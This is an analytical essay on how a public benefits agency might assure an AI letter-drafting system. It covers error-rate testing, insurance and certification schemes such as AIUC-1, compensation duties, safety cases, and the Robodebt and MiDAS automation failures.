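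Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared RoMA with an exact method on small networks and found differences of at most one percentage point. That is accurate enough to tell a 10% failure rate from a 20% one, but not to support a claim of 0.1%. They also tried RoMA on two small language models that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of sentences with one model and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores did not follow the curve even after the transformation, although the estimates were close to the exact figures. A model that writes whole letters has no short list of labels to score, so it is unclear how the agency would apply RoMA to its letters.

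Levy and Perl use a car's automatic emergency brake as their example. They set a limit of one failure per billion hours and divide it among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighted by how often each occurs. But they report no measured failure rate, so the example shows how to document a safety claim, not whether any braking system could meet the limit.

It also mixes up two units, since the limit is per hour while the tools estimate a probability per altered image. If the camera took ten images a second and any misread image counted as a failure, a limit of one failure per billion hours would allow only about 3 misread images in 100 trillion.

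Levy and Perl don't give the sample size either, but say developers can calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, it gives about 2.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> tests. The formula for clean runs would give 4.6 billion, because it uses the fact that no test failed. For the agency's 3,000 clean letters, Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% bound of 2.2% instead of 0.1%. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and might lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

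The first stage is worth keeping even without the second. An authority could set a limit of 1 wrong letter in 1,000 under stated operating conditions, and the agency could test whether the AI meets it by having lawyers check a random sample of letters. This test would measure the AI's ordinary mistakes, and it would work whether or not any scores follow a bell curve.

### What every bound assumes

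Even the simplest bound depends on four assumptions: the sample represents future cases, the tests are independent, the system stays the same, and the people marking the tests recognise errors. Government work makes all four harder to meet.

Agencies like to test on closed files because they already have answers for them. But closed files come from past applicants under past rules, and a recession might bring in people with several part-time jobs and unusual payslips. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert it for another. A supplier's error rate from another city's benefits office is therefore a reason to try the product, but the agency still has to run its own test. It should sample live applications and repeat the sampling during the year.

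Tests are not independent when they overlap. Running the same 300 letters ten times does not amount to 3,000 tests. Taking 100 letters from each of 30 offices can also mislead, because letters from one office may share a template and go wrong together. With a fairly low correlation of 0.05 between letters from the same office, the 3,000 letters would be worth only about 500 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.1% to roughly 0.6%. Drawing letters at random from the whole caseload avoids this problem, but it does not protect against a correlated failure that begins after the test, such as one caused by someone entering a wrong income limit.

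Any change to the system, including a correction, may invalidate earlier test results. If the provider updates the model every two months and each version needs 3,000 checked letters, the lawyers will read 18,000 letters a year, which takes about 3,000 hours. Suppose the lawyers find five mistakes, the provider rewrites the AI's instructions, and the AI's new versions of the same 3,000 letters contain no mistakes. The provider may have fixed only those five letters or introduced a fault that the old sample misses, so the agency needs a fresh sample. Conformal risk control has the same weakness. Its guarantee assumes that the model is fixed and that the model's training data is independent of the calibration cases (*ReCIRC*, 2026). An agency that calibrates on old files the provider used for training would get a threshold that is too lax.

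Lawyers get tired and miss errors, especially when almost every letter is correct. The agency can measure this by planting letters with known errors in the sample. If the lawyers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they are probably missing about a fifth of the real ones, and a bound of 0.1% should rise to roughly 0.125%, or from 200 letters a year to 250. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini expected this kind of doubt to matter more as computers made it easy to run very large numbers of tests. The agency could have another language model mark a million letters overnight, but lawyers would then have to re-mark a random sample of the letters the model had passed to find out how often it overlooks an error.

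## Insurance and compensation: promising to pay for errors

An error-rate bound of 1 in 1,000 still allows the benefits agency about 200 mistakes a year. The agency could work out what those mistakes cost and guarantee to pay for them, instead of debating whether the error rate is safe. "We will compensate everyone our system wrongly refuses" is a categorical claim. Its truth depends on whether the agency has the money and can find the people it wrongly refused, not on what the model writes.

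A price per error would also let managers apply Mashaw's test of whether a check costs less than the errors it prevents.

### Ordinary years and bad years

Suppose the AI's mistakes cost 200 applicants a year an average of €1,500 each, or €300,000 in total. If the mistakes are independent, the total will usually stay between about €260,000 and €340,000, so the agency can budget for it.

Suppose an update makes the model misread a common type of payslip, and the fault affects 5% of the 200,000 applications before anyone notices. Compensating those 10,000 people would cost €15 million, as much as 50 years of ordinary errors.

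An insurance policy divides such losses between the agency and an insurer. The premium is the yearly price. The deductible is the first part of the loss, which the agency pays itself, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion is a type of loss that the policy does not cover at all. With a deductible of €100,000 and a limit of €5 million a year, the bill would look like this:

| | Ordinary year | Year with the fault |
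| --- | --- | --- |
| Total loss | €300,000 | €15.3 million |
| Agency pays (deductible) | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Insurer pays | €200,000 | €5 million |
| Agency pays (above the limit) | €0 | €10.2 million |

If the fault happens once in 50 years on average, the insurer will pay out an average of about €300,000 a year, so it might charge €400,000 a year to cover its costs and make a profit. In an ordinary year, the agency would pay that €400,000 and get €200,000 back. The agency needs insurance mainly for the big fault, but the limit would leave it to pay two-thirds of the cost of that fault itself.

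The agency may not be able to recover the rest from its provider. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and other AI companies offer comparable terms.

### Why an insurer would inspect

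Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains by preventing losses. According to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), insurers therefore make safety standards a condition of cover, charge less for safer practices, audit or monitor their customers, and refuse to pay customers who broke the terms. The benefits agency's insurer might demand to see the lawyers' sample of letters after every model update.

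Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else pays for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard, and the deductible exists partly to limit it. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the research.

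His best example is nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers with very little data had estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

Cyber insurance is the main counterexample. CSIS summarises a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, insurers may have helped finance the criminals.

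AI should be easier to inspect than a nuclear plant, because an insurer can cheaply test how it fails. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, relies on this kind of testing. The insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular system, and the policy pays if the system does worse. An insurer that accepts a careless estimate of the error rate loses money, so its estimate deserves more trust than a supplier's marketing claims. However, the policy pays the customer, in this case the agency, so an applicant benefits only if the agency has separately promised to pass the money on.

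### When everyone uses the same model

Insurers can afford large losses because they pool them. Suppose 100 agencies each have a 1 in 50 chance per year of a €15 million fault, and one insurer covers them all in full. It should expect two faults a year, costing €30 million in total.

If the faults are independent, €90 million is enough to pay every claim in all but about one year in 250. But if all 100 agencies use the same model and the fault is in the model, the insurer owes nothing in 49 years out of 50 and €1.5 billion in the other. The average cost is still €30 million a year, but the insurer needs almost 17 times as much money on hand. It will probably charge far more, cap payouts at a low amount or refuse to sell the policy.

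Insurers can still pool the risk of some correlated failures. If one agency enters the wrong income limit, thousands of its applicants suffer, but the other 99 agencies have their own settings. The problem arises when agencies share a fault. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, said that insurers cannot afford an AI provider's mistake that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Governments have covered the largest losses from such risks themselves, as the United States did for nuclear accidents and terrorism. CSIS recommends preparing something similar for AI. This could help private companies, but for a government agency it is a little circular, since taxpayers would cover the largest losses of the insurer that was supposed to protect them.

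### AIUC-1

The most ambitious attempt to connect testing with insurance is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the San Francisco start-up where Trout works. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory. Certification has four stages:

1. AIUC-1 assessors compare the company's safeguards with the standard.
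2. The company fixes the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the live system, for example with prompt injection, and looks for invented answers and leaked data.
4. An auditor reviews the evidence.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the company needs a new audit every year.

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents and employs Limebear, got the first policy based on the standard in February 2026. Its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The testers designed these as attacks, so the results can't be converted into an error rate for ordinary callers. If the tests had been random samples of normal use with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.05% overall, or roughly 0.7% for each category. ElevenLabs didn't say in its announcement how many tests its agents failed. Limebear says that certification produces pass and fail rates for each category,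 and an agency considering a certified product should ask for them.

The main criticism concerns potential conflicts of interest. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The company seeking a certificate chooses both its auditor and the agent it submits. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it.

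AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, but how much it matters depends on how much of the loss AIUC itself bears. When the coding platform Lovable was certified in August 2026, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, provided the underwriting (Stan 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*). If other insurers carry most of the risk, AIUC's position is closer to that of a rating agency.

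More outside organisations are now involved in the scheme. The British standards body BSI audits companies' operational controls, and the American accountants' body AICPA joined AIUC in October 2026 to offer an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). This makes the audits more credible, but AIUC still writes the standard and sells the insurance.

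### Exclusions for generative AI

Most of the insurance market has instead been moving toward excluding AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard generative-AI exclusions to their general liability policies, which cover businesses and many public bodies against claims by other people. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, wrote the exclusions.

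| Form | What it removes when the harm arises from generative AI |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in policies for products and completed work |

*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, defines generative AI to include any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The benefits agency's language model would meet this definition, but its rules engine would not.

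It is hard to tell how many customers AI exclusions affect. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for them in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80% of large insurers' requests. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states. These are regulatory filings, and one filing could apply to many policies or to none. AIG, for instance, obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no current plans to do so. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that a Verisk executive who helped write the exclusion forms said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

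These forms may matter less to the benefits agency than the headlines suggest, because a wrongful refusal mostly causes financial loss, which a general liability policy would probably not have covered anyway. Exclusions in policies for professional mistakes are a greater concern. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* describes one from the insurer W.R. Berkley, which defines AI to include systems that generate recommendations or decisions. CSIS notes that Berkley's wording excludes claims over any "actual or alleged" use of AI. If an applicant's lawyer wrongly blamed the AI for a caseworker's mistake, the insurer could therefore have a reason not to pay.

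Jones Day, a law firm advising policyholders, expects courts to read such exclusions narrowly. But an agency would have to win that argument after the loss, so it is much better to get the insurer's answer in writing beforehand, although one public body found that asking was also risky.

### The agency that asked

The Upper Coastal Plain Council of Governments, which serves 46 local governments in North Carolina, was preparing a chatbot called AskAshleigh to help older people and their carers find public services. In *AI, Risk, and the Public Sector*, the council's director, Hiett, describes asking insurers during a renewal whether the council needed more cover. They told him none of their policies covered AI operations. The council then received 30 days' notice that its policy would end, which he attributes to his question.

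Several brokers were slow or didn't know how to insure AI, but he found one who could, and the council's cover never lapsed. If other agencies conclude they should keep quiet, insurers will know even less about the risks they carry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report led by AIUC, argues that most of the risk from AI agents is already in ordinary policies whose premiums don't account for it.

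Many American towns, counties and school districts use public risk pools instead of commercial insurers. The members pay into a shared fund, which covers their claims and often buys insurance against very large ones. A pool knows its members' work well and can put real pressure on them. In 2010 a Californian pool withdrew cover from the city of Maywood after a long run of claims, many of them about its police. The city then disbanded its police department and laid off its other staff.

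But the members of an insurance pool apply the same state rules and often buy the same software, so a single fault can affect many of them at once. British councils had a similar problem with asbestos. Most had used Municipal Mutual Insurance, which they owned together and which stopped taking new business in 1992. Two decades later, partly because of asbestos claims, councils had to pay some of the cost of losses they thought they had insured.

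A pool or insurer that wants agencies to take more care also has to reward them for it. In *From Early Warning to Emerging Liability*, Biglarzadeh, who works for a broker to public bodies, expects insurers to ask agencies more questions about AI but warns that good governance does not necessarily lower premiums.

### When the state insures itself

Central governments mostly carry their own losses. The UK Treasury advises departments generally not to buy commercial insurance, because the state can absorb losses and a premium also pays for the insurer's costs and profit. This makes financial sense, since a €15 million fault that could ruin a small town's budget would have little effect on a national one.

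Unfortunately, self-insurance also removes most of the reason to inspect. Trout makes this criticism of large companies that insure themselves through subsidiaries, which are not independent enough to be a real check. A self-insuring state has the same weakness, and it cannot go bankrupt the way a company can.

An agency may not have to pay for the losses its officials cause. In the United States, a permanent central fund, the Judgment Fund, pays most court judgments against federal agencies, and the agencies usually don't have to pay it back. The legal scholar Daryl Levinson argued in *Making Government Pay* (2000) that governments respond to political incentives, not financial ones, so making them pay compensation may not change their behaviour in any predictable way.

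A benefits agency can even have a financial incentive to make errors, because wrongful refusals save money. Suppose the €1,500 consists mostly of benefits that the agency should have paid. If only 40 of the 200 people complain, the agency pays €60,000 and keeps most of the other €240,000, so it saves more when fewer people notice the error.

A government can recreate some of the pressure by charging each body for its own losses. English hospital trusts pay into a state scheme that covers medical negligence, and since 2018 they have been able to recover part of their contribution by meeting ten maternity safety standards. But trusts certify their own compliance, and some have had to repay the money. If the benefits agency had to pay for its errors, the money should come from its running costs, not the benefits budget, so that its mistakes don't reduce the money available to other applicants.

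So a self-insuring state can feel the incentive, but only if somebody deliberately builds it in and someone outside the agency counts the errors.

### Harms that money does not repair

Suppose an asylum office uses a similar AI, and a letter gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. The applicant misses the real deadline, and the state sends her back to a country that imprisons her. A court could set a sum of money for this harm, as courts do for wrongful deaths. But the money would not free her, and the office might have no way of getting it to her.

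Here the office has to prevent the harm. It could use ordinary software to calculate the deadline and require an official to check which date the applicant was given before any removal. Compensation can partly repair other harms. €20,000 would help a family that lost its home because of a wrongful refusal, but the children may already have changed schools.

Offering only compensation also raises a problem of principle. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, distinguishes rights that others can take only with the owner's consent from rights they can take by paying a price set by the state. An agency that offered only compensation would be treating the right to a lawful decision as the second kind. It could rationally refuse someone whenever a proper check would cost more than the €1,500 compensation. Compensation is therefore defensible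 only in addition to the duty to decide correctly and to reverse wrong decisions.

### People who never find out

Ordinary insurance pays when someone makes a claim, and many wronged applicants never will. A woman who reads that her income is too high may believe it. Many of the 134,000 underpaid British pensioners had no idea that anything was wrong. The government eventually searched its records for them, but some died before it reached them.

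Automatic compensation removes the need to claim. Since 2019, British broadband companies in a scheme set up by the regulator Ofcom have automatically paid customers a fixed amount for problems such as slow repairs. Before the scheme, Ofcom found that customers received compensation in only about one case in seven. A benefits agency could likewise pay the missed benefit plus a fixed sum for each wrongful refusal, and more to anyone who can show a larger loss.

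This works only if the agency knows whom to pay, so it also needs a duty to search:

1. For every decision, the agency records the model version, the rules in force and the facts the AI extracted.
2. When anyone confirms an error that could affect other people, the agency has to look for similar cases within a fixed period.
3. It corrects those decisions and pays the people affected without requiring a claim.
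4. It publishes how many cases it searched, how many errors it found and how much it paid.

The agency can easily find cases affected by a wrong income limit by running the corrected rules on all 200,000 stored sets of facts and comparing the results. Misread payslips are harder to find. A different model could reread the documents and flag disagreements for caseworkers to check. If it flagged 6,000 files and each took ten minutes, the search would need about 1,000 hours, a small effort compared with a €15 million fault. Australia's Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt scheme, led to a further settlement of A$475 million in 2025.

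The agency still has a reason not to search too hard for people it wrongly refused, because each one it finds costs money. Random checks can fix this. If a sample of refused applications suggests that 200 refusals a year were wrong, the agency should pay €300,000 into a separate fund, even if it has identified only 40 of the people. Those 40 would receive €60,000, and the other €240,000 would be used to find and pay the rest. Any money left after a few years should go to something like free legal advice for applicants, because returning it to the agency would reward slow searching.

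## Safety cases: combining different kinds of claim

Permissions cannot stop the benefits agency's AI from wrongly recommending a refusal, tests cover only one version of the system, and compensation comes after the harm. Many safety engineers would therefore advise the agency to combine different kinds of claim in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. A certifier then judges the whole argument.

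### The parts of a safety case

A safety case contains claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. Suppose the agency claims that at most 1 in 1,000 letters misstates the law. Its evidence is that lawyers checked 3,000 letters and found no mistakes. Its argument is that this evidence is enough because the agency picked the letters at random from live applications, the AI has not changed since, and the lawyers reliably recognise mistakes.

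A good safety case also includes rebuttals, which are reasons the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. One rebuttal here is that the provider updated the model last week. The agency can answer it with new tests, limit the claim to the old version, or admit that the doubt remains.

Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill people. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did so after the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in 2017. Regulators set the safety goals and left operators to show how they would meet them, partly because detailed rules can fall behind a fast-changing technology.

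Lee and colleagues argue that no single kind of reasoning is enough for an AI safety case. An official can deduce that an AI with no network connection cannot send files over the network, but she can only estimate its error rate from a sample. If an argument relies on both kinds of claim, its conclusion is statistical. For example, even if a rules engine is perfect, the accuracy of its results still depends on how often the AI misreads payslips.

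### Aviation's two rules

Aviation regulators have long combined a statistical rule with a categorical one. The current US rule for large aircraft is in the Federal Aviation Administration's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Each catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure".

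The regulation defines an "extremely improbable" failure in words, as one that is not expected to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. The figure of 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour, or one in a billion, is in separate guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which does not have the force of law.

The figure of one per billion flight hours started as a rough budget. British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million hours. They later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the budget equally among them, which gave each one per billion hours.

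Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate its rate of catastrophic failure from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose the main part fails once per million hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its backup has a hidden fault. If the two are independent, both will fail together about once per billion hours. But if engineers cannot show that the failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and the categorical rule does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic. Because of this rule, a badly wrong estimate for one part should still not lead to the loss of the aircraft.

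A calculated probability of 10<sup>-9</sup> also does not make a failure acceptable if experience shows that it can happen. The categorical rule has exceptions too. Separate rules cover some engine failures, and engineers can disregard a single failure if any experienced person would agree that it would not happen. They may not use a probability calculation to reach that judgment.

The guidance does not quantify everything. It accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so it relies on a disciplined development process that is stricter where a failure would do more harm. It also treats the probability of crew errors as infeasible to calculate, so manufacturers have to show that the crew would notice a warning and could act on it without an excessive workload.

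The benefits agency could use this structure with its own numerical limit. Its categorical rule might be that no single mistake can cause a wrongful refusal, and its statistical rule might limit how often wrongful refusals happen. To meet the categorical rule, the caseworker who approves the AI's result would have to look at the payslip herself. If she sees only the AI's summary and the AI has misread the payslip, her mistake follows from the AI's, and an aviation engineer would count the two mistakes as one failure.

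### A safety case for the benefits agency

The agency's main claim could be that the AI, with its current model version, is safe enough to help caseworkers decide applications under this year's rules. Three smaller claims would support it.

| | Permissions | Tests | Monitoring and correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | No refusal goes out without a caseworker's decision | At most 1 in 1,000 drafted letters misstates the law | The agency finds and corrects wrongful refusals |
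| Evidence | Inspection of accounts, and attempts to get round the controls | 3,000 random letters without a mistake | Reviewers decide 40 random refusals again each week |
| Argument | The software accepts refusals only from caseworkers' accounts | The sample comes from live applications, and lawyers checked it | Reviewers trace each error to its cause and search for similar cases |
| Main rebuttal | A forgotten test account can still issue refusals | The provider has changed the model | The sample misses most individual errors |

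The monitoring claim is the weakest part of the safety case. It is the only claim that covers a wrong recommendation approved by a caseworker, which is probably the most common way for the AI to harm someone.

Suppose again that the agency refuses 40,000 applications a year and 800 of the refusals are wrong. Reviewers who check 40 refusals a week would see about 5% of them, and so would find roughly 40 of the 800 wrong ones. They would be more likely to detect a fault that affects many cases. If a new fault caused 1 in 20 refusals, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one of them within two weeks. If it caused 1 in 200, the agency would need about 15 weeks for a 95% chance, and a reviewer would still have to recognise the pattern.

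The claim that the agency "finds and corrects wrongful refusals" is therefore too strong. The agency could honestly claim that it estimates how many refusals are wrong and will probably notice a large fault within a few weeks. That also weakens the main claim, because hundreds of people a year would remain wrongly refused unless they appealed or the agency traced their cases to a known fault. The agency can pay for more reviews, give the AI a smaller role, or openly accept the risk.

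### Who benefits and who bears the risk

Even with a better monitoring claim, this safety case would not cover fairness. Habli and colleagues want a safety case to be balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). "Balanced" means weighing safety against other values such as fairness and privacy. "Integrated" means connecting the ethical and social questions to the technical ones, and "grounded" means using established safety practice, such as identifying hazards before choosing safeguards. The argument covers ethics first, then the whole system, then the AI model.

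The ethical part is the most useful addition for a public body. It includes a claim that the benefits and remaining risks are fairly distributed, and that no group bears the risk without benefiting. If all the wrong letters went to self-employed applicants, the claim about letters could still be true, but the fairness claim would be false.

Habli and colleagues also show how to connect a harm to a technical requirement. In one example, an AI system for treating sepsis recommended a large, sudden change in a drug dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Such changes can dangerously raise or lower blood pressure. The developers changed the training to penalise them, and the figure fell to 8%. An agency that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can still work from a harm back to a requirement. If a wrong date in a letter could cause someone to miss an appeal, the agency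 can require that ordinary software calculate the date.

### "No worse than before"

Agencies often don't know the right answer for each case, which makes an error rate hard to measure. Lee and colleagues published reusable templates in January 2026, including one for this situation. Its claim is that the new process is at least as safe as the old one, and anyone using the template must name the comparison, the acceptable difference and the evidence.

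They tried it on a government pilot for evaluating tenders, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. The developers did not train it on past decisions, because copying old scores would have inflated its agreement with people. On 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and a human were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans.

This is weak evidence that the new process is safe. If the percentages are shares of tenders, the difference is less than one tender in 200. More importantly, two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so an AI that shared the human reviewers' bias against small suppliers would look very consistent. The 5% acceptance threshold set by Lee and colleagues also seems generous. If it applies to the difference between the two processes, as seems likely from their formula, an AI inconsistent 8% of the time would still pass as "no worse" than people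 at 3%.

But a reader can find these problems quickly because the template requires authors to state the comparison and the threshold. This is an advantage over a supplier's general assurance that its product performs as well as staff do.

### Starting before the purchase

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also begun to write safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think many of these misunderstand the method. They often justify a release after development has finished, by arguing that tests found nothing dangerous. In aerospace, by contrast, an aircraft is safe because of decisions throughout its design, and not merely because it didn't crash when somebody tested it. (Habli is also the lead author of the BIG argument, so the two papers are not independent.)

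Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that gives evidence for a claim that the AI poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. The agency would make the same mistake if it cited 3,000 clean letters without explaining why next month's letters should resemble them.

Their criticism about timing is persuasive, but a public body can apply it only in part because it has no say in how a company trains a model. Its safety case should start before it signs the contract, when it can still demand test results, notice of updates or a different design. Two of the tools they recommend would also work well in an office. A hazard log lists each way the system could cause harm and who is dealing with it. A risk owner is a named person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk. At the benefits agency, that person would have to sign a statement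 that several hundred people wrongly refused each year may never hear from the agency again.

Feakins and colleagues' example safety case covers deception by AI models and help with weapons of mass destruction. It shows only the structure of a safety case, and much of its evidence has "X%" where a result should be.

The work also has to continue after launch. In Lee and colleagues' review, at most 10% of the 112 studies connected their claims to monitoring of the system in use. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes software that ties each claim to an exact version of the data or model and blocks a release that lacks the required evidence. More simply, the agency could let every test-based claim expire when the model changes, as long as the contract requires the provider to announce changes.

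### Objections and replies

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look only for evidence in its favour. An RAF Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. Feakins and colleagues report a similar worry from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases are bad for developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

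The best reply is to have someone else attack the argument. The agency could pay an independent team to write the rebuttals, and make sure its fee and future work do not depend on approval. It should also publish the safety case, leaving out only details that would help an attacker. A welfare adviser who has seen hundreds of refusal letters may notice a hazard that the engineers missed. Publication does little if nobody has to respond, so the agency should answer serious criticisms in the next version.

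Also, nobody can put a reliable number on confidence in the whole argument. If reviewers are 95% sure of each of ten necessary claims, and their doubts are independent, they should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. That figure applies to the whole argument only if the ten claims are enough to establish the conclusion, and there is no obvious way to calculate the chance that everyone has overlooked an eleventh.

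Habli and colleagues deal with this by attaching separate confidence arguments to particular points, such as whether the list of hazards is complete. These arguments don't produce an overall number for confidence, and the agency shouldn't invent one. It is more useful to tell the certifier which claim is weakest and what would happen if it were false.

Few agencies have the staff to review a safety case. Lee and colleagues suggest a shared checking service, run by government assurance bodies or accredited outsiders, and a registry where agencies can look up approved safety cases. If 100 agencies bought the same product, reviewers could examine the provider's part of the safety case once, and each agency would add evidence about its own permissions, applicants and monitoring. But a flaw the central reviewers missed would then be passed on to all 100 agencies.

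The objection that safety cases may not work is harder to answer. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that they are effective as a way of regulating, and that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. The inspections and tests inside a safety case are valuable anyway, but that does not show that arranging them into an argument improves decisions. Governments could test this fairly cheaply by planting known flaws in a safety case, such as an outdated test or a missing hazard, giving some reviewers the full argument and others only the evidence, and counting how many flaws each group finds.

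## Does a fixed rule keep decisions lawful?

Rule-based software is usually the easiest part of a safety case to defend, because officials can predict and trace what it does. But Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands applied fixed rules to tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and each took years to discover, or admit, that many of the results were unlawful.

### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how it worked:

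1. Take the person's income for the whole year from tax records.
2. Divide it equally among the year's 26 fortnights.
3. Compare that average with what the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, ask her to show that she did not under-report.
5. If she doesn't, demand the money back.

The second step is wrong because a person's entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

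| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income per fortnight, first half | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, second half | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, second half | A$500 | A$50 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the formula produces a debt of A$5,850.

Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the Robodebt scheme was unlawful, had worked full-time for six months before becoming a student. Uneven income like hers is not unusual. Among people with earnings, at most 10% had a stable income over the year, and the share was below 3% for youth payments, according to an analysis on the tax-policy site Austaxpolicy of data given to the royal commission on Robodebt.

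Officials had averaged incomes before, but the Law Society Journal reports that they did so fairly rarely and usually with the recipient's agreement. Robodebt made averaging the default and left recipients to disprove the result, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

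The software averaged everyone's income in the same way, as its designers intended, and a tester who compared its output with the specification would have found no errors. But the claim that the debts existed in law was false. A rule like Germany's section 35a might not have helped. It would have required the department to have a law permitting full automation, but would not have required anyone to compare the formula with benefits law.

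Several people did make that comparison. Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. In February 2015, ministers received a note saying the plan would need a change in the law. The version that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said no new legislation was required.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official deliberately misled colleagues in another department while that proposal was being prepared, and that another deliberately misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and the system ran for more than two years after that.

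Tribunal members also rejected averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it on everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that senior officials be told about significant tribunal decisions and that the new tribunal publish them.

A 2021 settlement paid about A$112 million in compensation. The royal commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation, and Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. Many people who repaid an averaged debt can either take A$1,750 without proving any loss or ask for an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for individual assessments will probably start in mid-2028, 13 years after the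 scheme began.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Robodebt and automated accusations of fraud. Its US$52 million system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), flagged 53,633 cases as fraudulent between October 2013 and August 2015. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* reports that the state later acknowledged failing to double-check the computer's conclusions and imposing large penalties automatically. Those penalties could reach four times the alleged overpayment.

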